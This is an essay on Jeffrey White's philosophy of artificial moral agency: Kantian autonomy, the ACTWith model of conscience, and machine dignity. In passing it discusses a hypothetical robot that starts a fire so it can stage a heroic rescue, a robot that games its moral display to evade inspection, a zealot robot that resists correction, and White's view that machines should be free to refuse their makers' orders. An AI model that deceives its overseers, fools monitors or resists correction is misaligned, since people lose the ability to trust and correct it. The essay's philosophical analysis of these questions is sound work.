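# Jeffrey White on artificial moral agency and the aims of machine ethics

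## Who is Jeffrey White, and which debate does White's work answer?

Jeffrey White is a philosopher who writes about conscience and artificial moral agency, which concerns whether a machine could be a moral agent and what it would need to be one. White holds that a machine is a full moral agent, with the standing of a competent adult, only if it governs itself and has a working conscience. A safe, obedient tool is not a moral agent on this view, however well it behaves.

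White's work belongs to machine ethics, the study of whether and how engineers can make machines act ethically. Researchers in the field call a machine that makes moral decisions or acts on moral grounds an artificial moral agent, or AMA. Their requirements for an AMA range from very few to nearly all those they would apply to a person, and much of White's disagreement with the field is about which kind it should try to build.

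### Career and writings

White took degrees in chemistry and philosophy before finishing a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Missouri in 2006. White's curriculum vitae gives the dissertation's title as *Conscience: toward the mechanism of morality*, and the subtitle fairly describes most of White's later work. White wants to know how a conscience works, in enough detail that an engineer could try to build one.

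White was an assistant professor at KAIST, a science and technology university in South Korea, from 2010 to 2015, and taught robot ethics among other courses. White then spent a year there as a researcher in cognitive robotics, and later taught in the Netherlands, at Twente (2018 to 2020) and Eindhoven (2021), where many of the students were engineers. Since 2017 White has also been a visiting researcher at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology with Jun Tani, whose group works in neurorobotics, which uses robots with brain-inspired controllers to study cognition. White and Tani have written together on consciousness and the self. In a short biography for the Lisbon philosophy institute IFILNOVA, White describes the common thread of the research as moral cognitive development in both natural and artificial agents. White also edits the student forum of *AI and Society*, which published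 many of White's later articles.

White's published work also began with conscience. At the 2008 World Congress of Philosophy, White introduced ACTWith, a model of moral cognition meant to describe conscience in people and machines. In another paper for the same congress, whose abstract is on the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, White complained that most accounts of Kant's ethics dwell on rationality and neglect conscience. *Understanding and Augmenting Human Morality* (2010) introduced the model more fully, and *Manufacturing Morality* (2013), a 65-page book chapter, applied it to machines. In that chapter, White described the ultimate goal of research into computational intelligence as a fully embodied, fully autonomous artificial agent, and added that such an agent must be able to act morally.

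White sets out the position on machines in most detail in *Autonomous Reboot*, a draft of more than fifty pages. *Autonomous Reboot* answers a challenge that the philosopher Ryan Tonkens put to machine ethicists in 2009, drawing on Kant, Aristotle and the biology of self-maintaining systems. The draft is undated, but White was at KAIST at the time and last consulted a web source for it on 31 March 2014. White had begun the project by 2012, when an earlier article on autonomous moral agency, *Autonomy Rebuilt*, was published.

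White later reworked the draft into two articles, which *AI and Society* printed back to back in 2022. They are much shorter, at thirteen pages each, and divide the material differently. The first half of the draft covers Aristotle, Kant, and whether building a moral machine would break Kant's moral law, and the second half covers what gives such a machine its dignity. The first published article sets out Tonkens's challenge and explains autonomy through Aristotle, while the second contains the reading of Kant and the accompanying argument that engineers may build the machine. The draft is therefore good evidence of what White thought around 2014, but weaker evidence of what White was prepared to defend in print eight years later.

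Two more recent texts matter for White's position. The 2023 editorial *Artificial thinking and doomsday projections* is an exchange on trust, ethics and safety between White and three colleagues at the journal. In *Augmenting morality through ethics education* (2025), White turns the ACTWith model back towards human beings and proposes it for training engineers, having already used it in technology ethics courses in South Korea and the Netherlands. White distrusts rule-following as a substitute for moral judgment in the people who design machines, as well as in the machines themselves. The preprint draws on a survey by Jessica Morley and colleagues, in which AI practitioners complained that frameworks of high-level principles felt "tick-boxy".

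### Moor's four levels

Machine ethics has a modest practical premise that does not require a machine with a conscience. Colin Allen, a philosopher who has worked on artificial moral agents with Wendell Wallach, explained it in an interview in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010). Utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists disagree about hard cases, Allen said, but they agree on a surprising amount of practical ethics, including that anyone we harm has at least a provisional moral claim against us. Most of the machines then making harmful decisions had no means of taking those harms into account, and an engineer can start to correct that without first deciding what a moral agent is.

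The four-level classification by James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, is usually used to judge how much a given machine has achieved. Moor first published it in 2006, revisited it in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), and wrote a popular version, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is the robotic camel jockey in Qatar, which has no moral capacities but reduced the demand for enslaved boys as riders.

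An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations in its design, usually about safety or security. A cash machine, for example, must hand over the right amount of money, so its makers program it to check the balance and often to limit daily withdrawals. Moor describes this as a kind of built-in virtue that comes from hardware and programming rather than from habit, as it would in a person.

An explicit ethical agent can pick out the ethically relevant information in a variety of situations, apply general principles to it and work out a reasonable resolution when the principles conflict. Moor had no real machine as an example and used the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before acting. The first law forbids them to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. Moor did not think the laws were adequate. A robot that took the first one literally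 might wander the world preventing accidents, or interfere with its owner's plans because they carried some risk. But it would be reasoning from principles, which puts it on the third level.

A full ethical agent also makes ethical judgments across a wide range of situations and can often justify them. It differs from an explicit agent in having metaphysical features that people usually attribute to one another: consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

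Moor recommended that the field aim for the third level, because implicit agents were not enough and full agents were too ambitious a goal, "at least for now". Moor also denied that a machine needs the features that only full agents have, such as consciousness and free will, to do ethics competently. A chess program has neither and plays good chess, because it gets the information it needs and processes it well. Moor suggested that people may need free will to overcome a weak or base nature, but that a robot need not be given such a nature and could be more like an angel. A practical advantage is that, on Moor's account, ethical robots below the fourth level would have no rights, so their owners could just repair one that malfunctioned.

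White calls Moor's classification the most influential to date and uses it throughout the draft, but with a change of emphasis. For White, the explicit agent acts according to principles that come from outside it, and is an indirect extension of human agency. Moor says almost the opposite, that explicit agents are the ones we can think of as acting *from* ethics, not merely according to it. The difference matters because White's objection to stopping at Moor's third level depends on the idea that an agent following someone else's principles is not really acting morally.

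### Tonkens's challenge

Machine ethicists had often asked whether they could program a given moral theory into a machine. In *A Challenge for Machine Ethics* (2009), Tonkens asked whether the theory itself would permit anyone to build such a machine. If not, the makers would be demanding obedience to a morality that they had violated by building it. Tonkens applied this test to Kant's ethics, one of the leading candidates for programming, and concluded that it would not permit building a Kantian machine.

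Kant held that all moral duties come from one supreme law, the categorical imperative, which he worded in several ways. Tonkens uses two of them. Under the formula of universal law, an agent must act only on principles it could will everyone to follow. The formula of humanity forbids treating anyone, oneself included, merely as a means and not also as an end, that is, as someone whose existence matters in its own right.

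Tonkens starts with the requirements for being a Kantian agent. In the passages White quotes, a moral action conforms to the categorical imperative, is done out of duty, and comes from a being that is both rational and free. This freedom includes the freedom to do wrong. On Tonkens's reading of Kant, people are moral agents only because they can give in to their appetites, so a machine without that option might always behave well without ever acting morally.

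According to Tonkens, machine ethicists want to remove that option. They want a robot that is always ethical, and they would get it by letting programmed rules settle every action in advance. Tonkens gives the example of a military robot that cannot hold its fire when it receives a sound order to shoot. Morality in such a machine would amount to an "unchallengeable inclination", which for Kant is close to the opposite of morality. So machine ethicists do not want a machine that would meet Kant's standard.

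Tonkens's premise overstates what at least one prominent machine ethicist was asking for. In the same year, Moor wrote that robots, like people, need not be perfect to be ethically competent, and proposed judging them case by case on the quality of their decisions and justifications. A weaker version of the premise still holds, because Moor did want robots that resist temptation automatically, and such robots would not be free in the sense Tonkens takes from Kant. Tonkens and Moor differ over whether the possibility of going wrong is part of being moral or only a human handicap.

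Tonkens argues that anyone who still builds a free and rational machine breaks the categorical imperative on both formulas. The reasons people give for developing AMAs all concern serving human ends, so the builder treats the machine merely as a means from the start. This wrongs the machine only because it is free and rational, unlike a cash machine. The builder is also a hypocrite, holding the machine to a law while claiming an exemption from it, a principle no one could will for everyone.

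In what Tonkens calls the worst case, a consistent Kantian machine would apply the moral law to its own origins, find its existence incompatible with that law, and have to regard itself as "something morally abhorrent".

The last part of the challenge is about rights. To be an end in itself, the machine would need dignity, the respect of all other moral agents, and equal membership in the moral community, which brings rights, opportunities and a status like those of human beings. Tonkens thinks the default should be to refuse machines all of this, assumes that machine ethicists do not wish to grant it either, and places the burden of proof on anyone who does. Unlike the other objections, this one appeals to what people are willing to do, and a Kantian who met a free and rational machine would owe it respect whether or not people wanted to give it. Still, the objection identifies a real reason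 for stopping at Moor's third level, where the question of rights does not come up.

White presents the challenge as a dilemma in which machine ethicists lose either way. If they fail to build a truly moral machine, their machines will always need human direction, and people can handle the ethical problems accordingly. White considers this outcome more likely in practice but sets it aside because success is the philosophically interesting case. If they succeed, they face the charge that building the machine is itself immoral, as well as an unwillingness to accept it as an equal.

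Tonkens advised looking for a moral theory other than Kant's. White keeps Kant's theory and tries to meet the challenge as it stands, partly because of two other philosophers who thought that machine ethics had exposed a gap in human ethics. Anthony Beavers feared that explaining morality as mechanical causation would lead to "ethical nihilism", in which notions like conscience and duty drop out of use. Wallach wanted a comprehensive account of how moral agents reach decisions. White hopes that one theory, covering both humans and machines, will answer all three.

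White replies to Tonkens that autonomy in Kant's sense means giving oneself laws as a member of a moral community, which does not exclude machines. White concludes that engineers may, and perhaps must, build an autonomous machine, provided they let it exist as an end in itself. White argues that a conscience would make such a machine trustworthy. White understands conscience as a process that compares the agent's situation and possible actions with an ideal, and the ACTWith model is meant to describe this process. In White's view, a machine with a working conscience would earn the dignity and rights that Tonkens would withhold, and a machine ethics that aimed only for safe, rule-bound tools would have the wrong goal.

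## What does White mean by autonomy, and may we build a machine that has it?

In the draft of *Autonomous Reboot* from about 2014, White calls an agent autonomous only if it acts on laws it gives itself as a member of a moral community. This is a much higher standard than that of engineers, who usually call a machine autonomous when it can work without supervision. White draws the stricter definition from the Greek city, Aristotle and Kant, and then looks for a basis in biology that machines could share with people.

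### From the Greek city to the kingdom of ends

"Autonomous" combines the Greek words for self and law, and the Greeks first applied it to cities. A city was autonomous if its members lived by laws that came from their own customs and circumstances rather than from an outside power. White stresses that the self in self-government was originally a group. Individuals counted as persons because they took part in the group's common life, and someone who contributed nothing to that life had no standing in it.

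White takes his account of that part from Aristotle, who called man a political animal and held that a thing's nature is its end, meaning what it does when fully developed. People have a social instinct and a sense of what is just, so White concludes that a person's proper work is to administer justice. Someone without that sense is an outcast, whom Aristotle compared to an isolated piece in a game of draughts. In White's view, a selfish man who does whatever he likes is therefore not autonomous.

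Aristotle's account is not enough for White, because a city can govern itself and still be unjust. Aristotle himself defended slavery. Kant makes every rational being a lawmaker. White describes the Kantian agent as a sovereign who answers to no outside authority but is also the first subject of the laws it makes. Those laws are for the kingdom of ends, Kant's ideal community in which all members live under common laws and no one treats anyone merely as a means. No such community exists yet. Kant thought that people could bring it about by acting as if they already belonged to it, and for White, autonomy consists in acting this way.

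Kant thought that autonomy gives dignity to human beings and to "every other intelligent nature." White takes this wording seriously. The definition would not exclude a machine that could take up the purpose of making the kingdom of ends real.

### Why an autonomous agent may still follow orders

A machine that cannot depart from its programmed rules is heteronomous, because something other than its own reason directs it. White compares such rules to habit or compulsion in a person. Better rules would not make the machine autonomous, since it would follow bad rules just as strictly.

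Autonomous agents often do what they are told. People freely hand over control when they join a team or a family, and White regards this ability as essential to autonomy, provided that the agent can also refuse. He imagines a household robot that stops sweeping the floor to rescue a neighbour's cat from a fire. On an ordinary day the robot would just sweep, and nobody could distinguish it from one that would keep sweeping during the fire. Even the rescue would be inconclusive, because a cunning robot might start the fire to look like a hero. Whether an agent is autonomous depends on why it obeys and on what it would do if the order were wrong, so a long record of obedience is poor evidence either way.

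### The biological basis

White's biological starting point is autopoiesis, the process by which a living system produces and maintains itself. A cell's metabolism produces its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals the metabolism needs. The cell survives some disturbances by changing its state, while others destroy it. The cell also changes its surroundings and then depends on those changes. White calls this fit between an agent and its world a niche, and extends the idea from cells to whole organisms, societies and a person's ideals.

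An organism that only reacted to its surroundings would have little room to govern itself. White therefore adds decoupling, which means reducing the direct effect of the environment so that internal processes can regulate behaviour. The simplest example in the draft is a micelle, a tiny cluster of molecules whose structure shields its interior. People can decouple much further by ignoring what is in front of them, imagining and comparing several possible situations, and stating principles for choosing between them. An agent with these abilities can apply Kant's test by imagining everyone acting on its principle and checking whether it could will the result. White identifies free will with this capacity to step back from present pressures and work with others towards a shared future.

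White then tries to argue from biology to Kant. He holds that an agent is autonomous to the degree that the world it creates through its actions supports more agency of the same kind. All human beings have the potential for such agency, so an agent should aim for a niche that supports everyone's. White identifies this niche with Kant's kingdom of ends and calls it the necessary end of autonomous agency, not just one possible end.

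This last step is hard to accept. A parasite maintains itself by harming its host, and a tyrant can create a world that supports only the tyrant's agency. White partly concedes this. Kant defined life as the ability to act on desire, and White comments that desire pulls towards a "kingdom of trends" instead of a kingdom of ends. White answers that a rational agent who breaks the moral law acts against the purposes of its own organisation and wrecks its own niche. That is plausible for people, who need one another's cooperation, but much less so for a machine powerful enough to do without us.

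Such a machine is also the one people worry about most. Wheeler's handbook chapter on AI, *Autonomy*, begins with the fear of a superintelligence whose self-generated goals diverge radically from ours. Fourie (2025) notes that self-preservation is also among the instrumental goals that concern alignment researchers, which are goals an AI system might adopt because they help with whatever else it is trying to do. Self-maintenance gives an agent a reason to protect itself and whatever it depends on, but that could easily exclude humanity.

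White's later work could support a better answer. In *On a Possible Basis for Metaphysical Self Development in Natural and Artificial Systems*, White (2022) discusses a "metaphysical I", a sense of self tied to moral convictions that stay constant as the environment changes. If this is the self that an agent maintains, then preserving itself includes preserving its morality. But the convictions would have to be good, since a fanatic's convictions also stay constant.

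Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, take another route to the moral law, one that doesn't depend on biology. They define an autonomous action as behaviour that can be explained both by its causes and by the agent's reasons. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, and ethical principles are conditions of coherence. Suppose I lie because it is convenient to deceive people. If that reason justifies my lie, it justifies the same lie for anyone who has the same reason. But if everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies and I would deceive no one. My reasons are therefore incoherent and can't explain my lie, so it was not an autonomous action. Lying to the police to protect Anne Frank passes the test, because even if everyone with that reason lied and the police stopped believing them, the lie would still avoid revealing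 where she was.

Hooker and Kim conclude that a truly autonomous machine has to be ethical. It would not need feelings, but it would have to give reasons for its choices, and they regard a neural network's output as only a cause of a choice rather than a reason for it.

This fills the gap in White's account but creates another problem. If unethical behaviour is never autonomous action, it is unclear how anyone could freely do wrong, as Tonkens thought a Kantian agent must be able to do. One of the principles that Hooker and Kim derive also looks too strict, since it rules out plans that interfere with another agent's plans. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, challenges a formal version of this principle with the example of two party guests who both want the last slice of brie. The guest who reaches the table first thwarts the other's plan but does nothing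 wrong.

### Does it matter what the agent is made of?

White relies on self-maintenance, even though it is also a standard reason for denying that robots can be autonomous. Tom Ziemke, whom White discusses at length, argued that people merely ascribe autonomy to robots, whereas true autonomy emerges when a living thing organises itself. Kant similarly distinguished organisms from machines because only an organism's parts produce one another.

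White grants that life contributes to moral agency. A moral agent must have a tension between what it wants and what duty requires, and in people that tension comes from having a body with needs. But White thinks it could arise in other ways. For him, the agent need only act from duty, from its own resources, and identify itself with everyone else who does the same. Requiring anything more, such as a natural birth, "is beginning to look like prejudice". White also doesn't think Kant requires a soul. The agent only has to conceive of itself as free, as if immortal, and as aiming at a supreme good.

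The philosopher Laszlo Versenyi had reached a similar view in 1974. Versenyi argued that a perfectly safe robot would need almost infinite knowledge of what helps and harms people, and that the only way to make robots safe was to make them "morally isomorphic" with us, meaning identical in structure and programming. White narrows this to the structure that matters for morality.

I think White is trying to have it both ways here, or at least has left the choice open.

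If autonomy requires literal self-production, most robots lack it, because people make their parts and supply their power. If something that works like self-production is enough, then autonomy requires a certain pattern of functions, which the biology only illustrates.

Charles Lassiter, a philosopher who replied to White in the same issue of *AI and Society*, thinks White has to take the second option. Lassiter argues that White is strongly committed to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. Lassiter rejects functionalism because of 4E cognition, a family of theories on which thinking depends on an agent's body and surroundings. Lassiter instead proposes that machines count as autonomous when we, as members of the moral community, adopt reactive attitudes to their actions. Reactive attitudes are responses such as resentment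 and gratitude, which P. F. Strawson placed at the centre of holding people responsible.

White's 2023 CV lists no reply to Lassiter, so the following answers are reconstructions. White could say that people and machines must share a way of being bound up with a body and a world, which is more than a program. An earlier paper, *From Biological to Synthetic Neurorobotics Approaches to Understanding the Structure Essential to Consciousness* (White and Tani, 2017), points in this direction. It starts from John Searle's view that consciousness is biological and uses robots to study the "dynamic structure" behind it. This answer would bring White closer to 4E cognition and rule out many machines. But a structure that different materials can share is still functional in a broad sense, so Lassiter would be at least partly right.

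White has a stronger answer on reactive attitudes. The draft points out that colonial powers withheld moral status from the peoples they ruled. Those people were autonomous all along, and the colonisers' attitudes were mistaken. Lassiter could reply that only appropriate attitudes count, but would then have to explain what makes an attitude appropriate. The obvious explanation is something about the agent.

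Other critics doubt that a machine could meet Kant's conditions. Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, argue that Kantian reasoning involves both a struggle between inclination and law and the ability to turn one's own principles into universal laws. They conclude that artificial agents cannot be Kantian agents in the real sense. White agrees that Kantian reasoning involves this struggle but denies that only humans could have it. Sanwoolu (2025) argues that AI systems are heteronomous because their law comes from programming, but that developers can still use Kant's universal law test to align them. But the outside origin of an agent's law cannot be enough to make the agent heteronomous, or upbringing would make people heteronomous too. White's account requires a machine that can examine what its makers gave it and reject some of it.

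In the doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that such a machine would be hard to build because moral agents must be both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons, though not necessarily conscious, and artificial agents normally fail to be both at once. The two requirements might conflict because firmly instilling the right responses makes them less the machine's own, while leaving more to the machine makes it less certain to care about morality. Gudmunsen proposes letting artificial agents evolve into moral agents. This resembles White's hope that an agent's ends could grow out of its own activity, and it carries a similar risk, since evolution favours what survives, which may not be what is moral. Gudmunsen expects the process to produce autonomous agents that respond to some moral reasons, even if they are not quite moral agents.

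### May an engineer build one?

Suppose that someone could build an autonomous machine. Tonkens's objection was that the builder would be treating it merely as a means. White's reply in the draft turns on conscience, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Kant held that people who have followed their conscience have done all that morality can demand of them, and that their duty is to cultivate it.
2. An engineer can create an autonomous machine in good conscience and leave it free to follow its own conscience, as an end in itself.
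3. An engineer who does this does not treat the machine merely as a means, and gives it no reason to find its own existence abhorrent.
4. So building the machine need not violate the categorical imperative.

The appeal to good conscience is a weak reply to Tonkens's charge that building the machine is wrong. In the passage White relies on, Kant also says that people can be mistaken about whether something is a duty, so a sincere engineer may be free of blame and still have done something wrong.

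The second premise helps White more. Kant forbids treating others *merely* as means, and people often have mixed reasons for creating someone. Parents who hope their child will run the family business don't wrong the child, as long as they let the child choose another life. White similarly says that engineers should answer for their "offspring" as parents do. This answers Tonkens's objection only for builders who would let the machine refuse the work they made it for. A company that built autonomous machines to sell as obedient servants would still be doing what Tonkens condemned.

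White also wants to show that building such machines may be a duty, and takes the argument from Versenyi:

1. A moral agent is an end in itself, whatever kind of body it has.
2. The moral law tells us to pursue moral ends, which are not the same as human ends.
3. If we are able to further moral ends by building moral robots, then not doing so neglects one of our natural gifts.
4. No one can will the neglect of natural gifts as a universal law, and it also fails to respect the humanity in ourselves.
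5. So if we can build moral robots, we must.

White calls this case compelling but sets it aside, because the point is only that Kantian machines are not obviously contrary to Kant's ethics. Early in the draft, though, White goes further and sets out to show that Kant's law requires us to create fully autonomous machines. The published 2022 article on Kant again presents such a machine as a goal for machine ethics that is both possible and necessary.

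Versenyi's argument does not support that stronger claim. Kant thought we have a duty to develop our talents, but he left people a good deal of freedom in deciding which ones. Someone who could build moral robots but becomes a surgeon instead has not neglected their gifts. The argument would also imply that most people must have as many children as they can, since having children creates new moral agents, and hardly anyone thinks Kant's law requires that. To establish a duty to build moral robots, White would have to show that they would do some good that we are obliged to bring about and cannot bring about in another way.

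## What is conscience on White's account, and could a machine have one?

White thinks engineers may build an autonomous machine only if it can follow its own conscience, so the case for building one depends on what a conscience is. On White's account, conscience mainly compares outcomes, which it has to do before it can warn us against one and not another. The inner voice that people often picture as conscience, warning them against doing wrong, is only the most noticeable part of this larger process.

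White (2010), in *Understanding and Augmenting Human Morality*, derives this idea from the word itself. "Con-" means together, and White takes "science" broadly, to mean the situation that someone occupies and understands. On this reading, conscience holds situations together and registers how they differ. The etymology is a useful summary of the view but doesn't prove it.

White also regards conscience as an extension of homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps itself stable as its surroundings change. In *A General Theory of Moral Agency Grounding Computational Implementations* (the subtitle of the 2013 chapter *Manufacturing Morality*), White illustrates this with a television remote control. White felt no discomfort at crossing the room to change the channel before remote controls existed, but someone who has lost their remote does mind, because they can compare their situation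 with an easier one. White pictures conscience as a spring stretched between the agent's present situation and a possible one. The tension motivates the agent to move, so White reads "intention" as "in-tension".

### The ACTWith model

ACTWith stands for "As-if Coming-to-Terms-With". The "as-if" part is feeling what it would be like to be in a situation, one's own or someone else's. "Coming to terms with" the situation means working out an understanding of it. In each respect, an agent can be open, taking in something new, or closed, relying on what it already has.

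White based the closed states on disgust and the open states on mirror systems, which are active in the brain both when we do something and when we watch others do it. His division between a feeling level and a reasoning level draws partly on CLARION, Ron Sun's computer model of human learning. White prefers hybrid designs like this because they can accept rules from outside and test and revise them through experience.

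The two parts give four modes. White explains each by imagining a person who is stuck in it.

| As-if / coming to terms | What the agent does | Someone stuck in this mode |
|---|---|---|
| Open / closed | Feels out a situation, but understands it only through past experience | A police officer who lets people off because they meant no harm |
| Open / open | Feels out the situation and lets it change their understanding | A saint |
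| Closed / open | Takes in explanations without sharing the feeling | An officer who dutifully records what people say and applies the law regardless |
| Closed / closed | Acts or reflects on the basis of what they already have | A psychopath |

A healthy agent goes through the modes in this order and then starts again. Suppose a man walking down an icy street comes across a sick, ragged stranger warming himself over a manhole cover. The man may first have to overcome disgust. He then draws on his own past experience to imagine the stranger's situation (open/closed). He looks more closely or starts a conversation, and lets what he learns change his understanding (open/open). Next he absorbs the situation as though it were his own, and feels how far it is from his actual one (closed/open). Finally he acts, perhaps by giving the stranger some money, or repeats the cycle to understand more (closed/closed).

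White (2013), in *Models of Moral Cognition*, adds the image of an inchworm ridden by a mollusc. The worm stretches towards a new situation while its tail stays in the old one, and the mollusc opens to take in what is there. The warning voice comes just before the worm lifts its tail. White thinks that conscience at this moment rejects the person one would become, rather than the action or its result. His example is Socrates, who refused to help arrest Leon of Salamis and credited an inner "daemon" with keeping him from injustice.

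White expects moral rules to come out of this process. After enough encounters like the one on the icy street, an agent should arrive at the rule not to put others in situations it would not seek for itself. This is White's version of Kant's categorical imperative. His approach reverses the usual engineering one, where the programmer supplies the rules and the machine applies them.

The modes are not very precisely defined, though. In both of the 2013 texts, White applies the model's steps to the same passage from Adam Smith, about imagining oneself in a suffering man's place. In the book chapter, the passage covers two full cycles and the start of a third, while in *Models of Moral Cognition* it covers roughly one. Entering "as it were" into the other man's body is labelled closed/open in the chapter but open/open in the paper. White also fits the steps to models by the psychologist Jonathan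 Haidt and the philosopher Paul Thagard, and takes this as evidence that ACTWith is more fundamental than either. But labels applied this loosely would fit almost any account of moral thinking, so the fit is weak evidence.

### How a conscience fails

In the 2010 paper, White calls closed/closed "the mode of the psychopath", although everyone passes through that mode when they act. The psychopath is distinctive in being habitually closed to other people. White imagines a second passer-by who shuts out the stranger in disgust and thinks instead about a trip to Disney World or a meal with a mistress. The man's cycle still runs, but only on his own past and future. White concludes that nobody literally lacks a conscience, and counts it as an advantage of the model that one mechanism explains both very good and very bad people.

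The closed/closed label doesn't fit every psychopath. A con artist may be very curious about what a victim believes and wants without caring about the victim, and that sounds more like closed/open. White partly allows for this by noting that people can be open to their own prospects while taking an interest in others only to learn about their own place in the world.

It is harder to see why anyone would stay open. If agents seek situations that require little energy, walking past the stranger is the easier option. White admits that closed people tend to get ahead, while open people carry a growing burden as more of the people around them fall into desperate situations. The spring explains why a passer-by would want to relieve a tension he already feels, but he could also relieve it by looking away.

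White answers, drawing on Kant, that agents also compare themselves with moral exemplars, real or ideal people they revere and want to resemble. Someone who looks away becomes a person he despises. So conscience needs an ideal as well as a preference for comfort.

The draft of *Autonomous Reboot* makes the kingdom of ends central, as the constant standard with which conscience compares every situation. The agent sees itself both as a creature with needs and as a member of that ideal community, and judges itself by the distance between the two. White treats this distance as an error to correct, and says a working conscience is one that counts the right kinds of errors. A person feels the distance as self-reproach, but White thinks an engineer could measure it, much as one measures the tension in a spring.

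This also makes Tonkens's worst case, a machine that finds itself morally abhorrent, look different. White thinks a moral machine must be capable of self-disgust, because Kant held that the dread of finding oneself contemptible is the best guard against corrupt motives.

### The robot and the cat

White's example of a household robot that leaves its sweeping to save a neighbour's cat from a fire shows what this account adds to judging behaviour. The robot watches from nearby, talks to witnesses and contacts the fire department. It notes that the fire is some way from the cat, reaches through a window, and holds the animal until someone suitable can take it. The cat comes easily because the robot, without being ordered to, has spent months befriending it, for instance by letting it lick the egg off the breakfast plates before washing them.

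The cunning robot that sets the fire itself could carry out the same rescue. On White's account the two robots still differ greatly, because they compare different situations. The rescuer responds to the gap between the cat's situation and a better one, while the fire-setter responds to the gap between its present reputation and the one it wants. White calls the fire-setter a robotic psychopath. In the ACTWith model, it is open to its own prospects and closed to the cat's.

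The model explains why we should judge the robots differently, but it does not help an observer tell which of them rescued the cat. The robot that set the fire could have befriended the cat too. Moor's test of how well a robot justifies its decisions would not help, since a robot clever enough to plan the hoax could also justify the rescue convincingly. An arson investigation might expose that robot, but it would not expose one that is willing to start a fire and has not yet had a reason to, since that robot has no record of wrongdoing. An observer would have to examine its internal workings to distinguish it from a good robot.

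### Dignity and a conscience on display

White proposes to make the machine's internal state easy to inspect. A light would turn from blue to red as the actions the machine was considering moved away from the ideal, and a number on its chest would show how well it had acted. White writes that such a robot's morality would be "self-evident", and that anyone could check it directly, which nobody can do with a human being.

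The display would expose the fire-setter only if it showed the comparison that determines the robot's behavior. A robot that stages rescues has a strong incentive to keep its light showing blue. The engineers would need a reading that the robot could not influence, and White doesn't explain how they would get one.

White's argument for the machine's dignity and rights is roughly this:

1. People have dignity because they can govern themselves by the moral law, and not because they are human.
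2. A machine with a working conscience governs itself in this way, since it judges what its actions would make of it and can refuse to become that.
3. An agent that acts for the sake of the moral community earns a place in it.
4. So the other members owe the machine the respect they owe one another.

White seems to base dignity on both the capacity for self-government and good conduct, but someone can have that capacity without behaving well. A criminal still has it, and Kant would not say that he had lost his dignity by misusing it. White, however, says that agents lose their claim to membership to the extent that they fall short.

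People may "afford the luxury of dignity" to machines once all the readings on the display are good, and the robot may then cover its instrument panel. Human beings don't have to pass an inspection before being allowed some privacy. Probation might be sensible for a new and powerful kind of agent, but it is not yet the equal membership that White set out to defend.

### Perfect reliability and the zealot

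White even calls these machines "perfectly reliable". Yet early in the same draft, White accepts Tonkens's point that a genuine Kantian agent must be free enough to act immorally sometimes. White takes a firmer position in the 2013 chapter, in response to a suggestion that Colin Allen and two co-authors made in 2000 that it might be acceptable to program a computer to be incapable of moral failure. White replied that an agent unable to make a moral mistake could hardly judge whether anything was right or wrong.

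Limiting White's claim to intentions would not resolve the conflict, because the freedom to act immorally includes the freedom to intend something wrong. On this reading, the machine would always try to do the right thing, though it might fail through bad luck or ignorance. The draft supports this reading, because the harmony it says a good agent feels does not depend on consequences.

White also argues that an agent in harmony with its ideal will be reluctant to give it up, and that only strong compulsion could make it do so. That is a good reason to expect stability, though even people of firm character, who are hard to corrupt, can occasionally be corrupted. White says the reliability of machines will likewise depend on "how thoroughly we corrupt them".

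Stability doesn't make a robot safe if its ideal is bad. White imagines a robot zealot that feels an especially urgent pull towards its ideal state of affairs, and he doesn't treat it as a danger. But if its ideal were a world without some group of people, the same mechanism would measure the distance to that world, correct the robot's errors and resist attempts to change its mind, while the light stayed blue.

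White would say, correctly, that such a world is not the kingdom of ends, but nothing in the mechanism of comparison makes an agent choose the kingdom of ends. He comes close to conceding this in a footnote to the 2013 chapter about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had suggested that an artificial agent might be fixated on any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. White objects that agents seek comfortable situations, so their goals are less arbitrary than Bostrom thinks. But he grants that making paperclips could lead to comfort for an agent with the right "satisfaction conditions". An engineer who gave an agent those conditions by mistake would build the kind of agent Bostrom described.

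The open modes of ACTWith offer better protection. A zealot that took in its victims' situations and let them change its understanding would find it harder to remain a zealot. An inspector should therefore ask whom a machine is open to, as well as how close it is to its ideal. Openness would not stop a zealot that understood the suffering and thought the cause justified it. White relies mostly on upbringing to guard against that kind of zealot. Machines will take their first exemplars from the people around them, so White warns that we can't expect them to behave morally if we don't.

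### Does a conscience have to feel like anything?

In the draft, White writes that what the pull towards the ideal ultimately feels like "is not a question". On White's view, a machine needs the capacity for this condition but need not feel it at any given moment. The comparison with measurable springs suggests that a machine which never felt anything could have a conscience, though White might only mean that agents keep their consciences while they are asleep or distracted, which hardly anyone would deny.

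Many philosophers would reject the bolder claim. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, collects their reasons. Himma holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. Véliz argues that algorithms are "moral zombies" that lack autonomy and cannot respond to reasons, because they are not sentient. Rodogno argues that understanding moral wrongness requires experiencing moral emotions.

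Semler disagrees with all of them about whether a moral agent needs phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like to be that being. Semler accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, which only means that information in one part of the mind is available to other parts, such as memory and reasoning. But Semler argues that a being could act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding without phenomenal consciousness.

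According to the argument about action, moral agents must act intentionally, which on the standard theory requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker to write on a whiteboard, without feeling anything in particular.

These examples all involve conscious people, so they don't show that a being could believe or want something if it had never felt anything. The leading theories of belief support Semler better. They define belief by what it represents, how it shows in behaviour or what it causes, and none of these definitions includes feeling.

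If Semler is right, White can drop consciousness from the requirements for moral agency. But half of the ACTWith model is about feeling, which poses a further problem for White. If being open to another's situation means feeling it, a machine that feels nothing can never enter the open/closed or open/open modes. At best it would act like the officer who records every statement and applies the law regardless.

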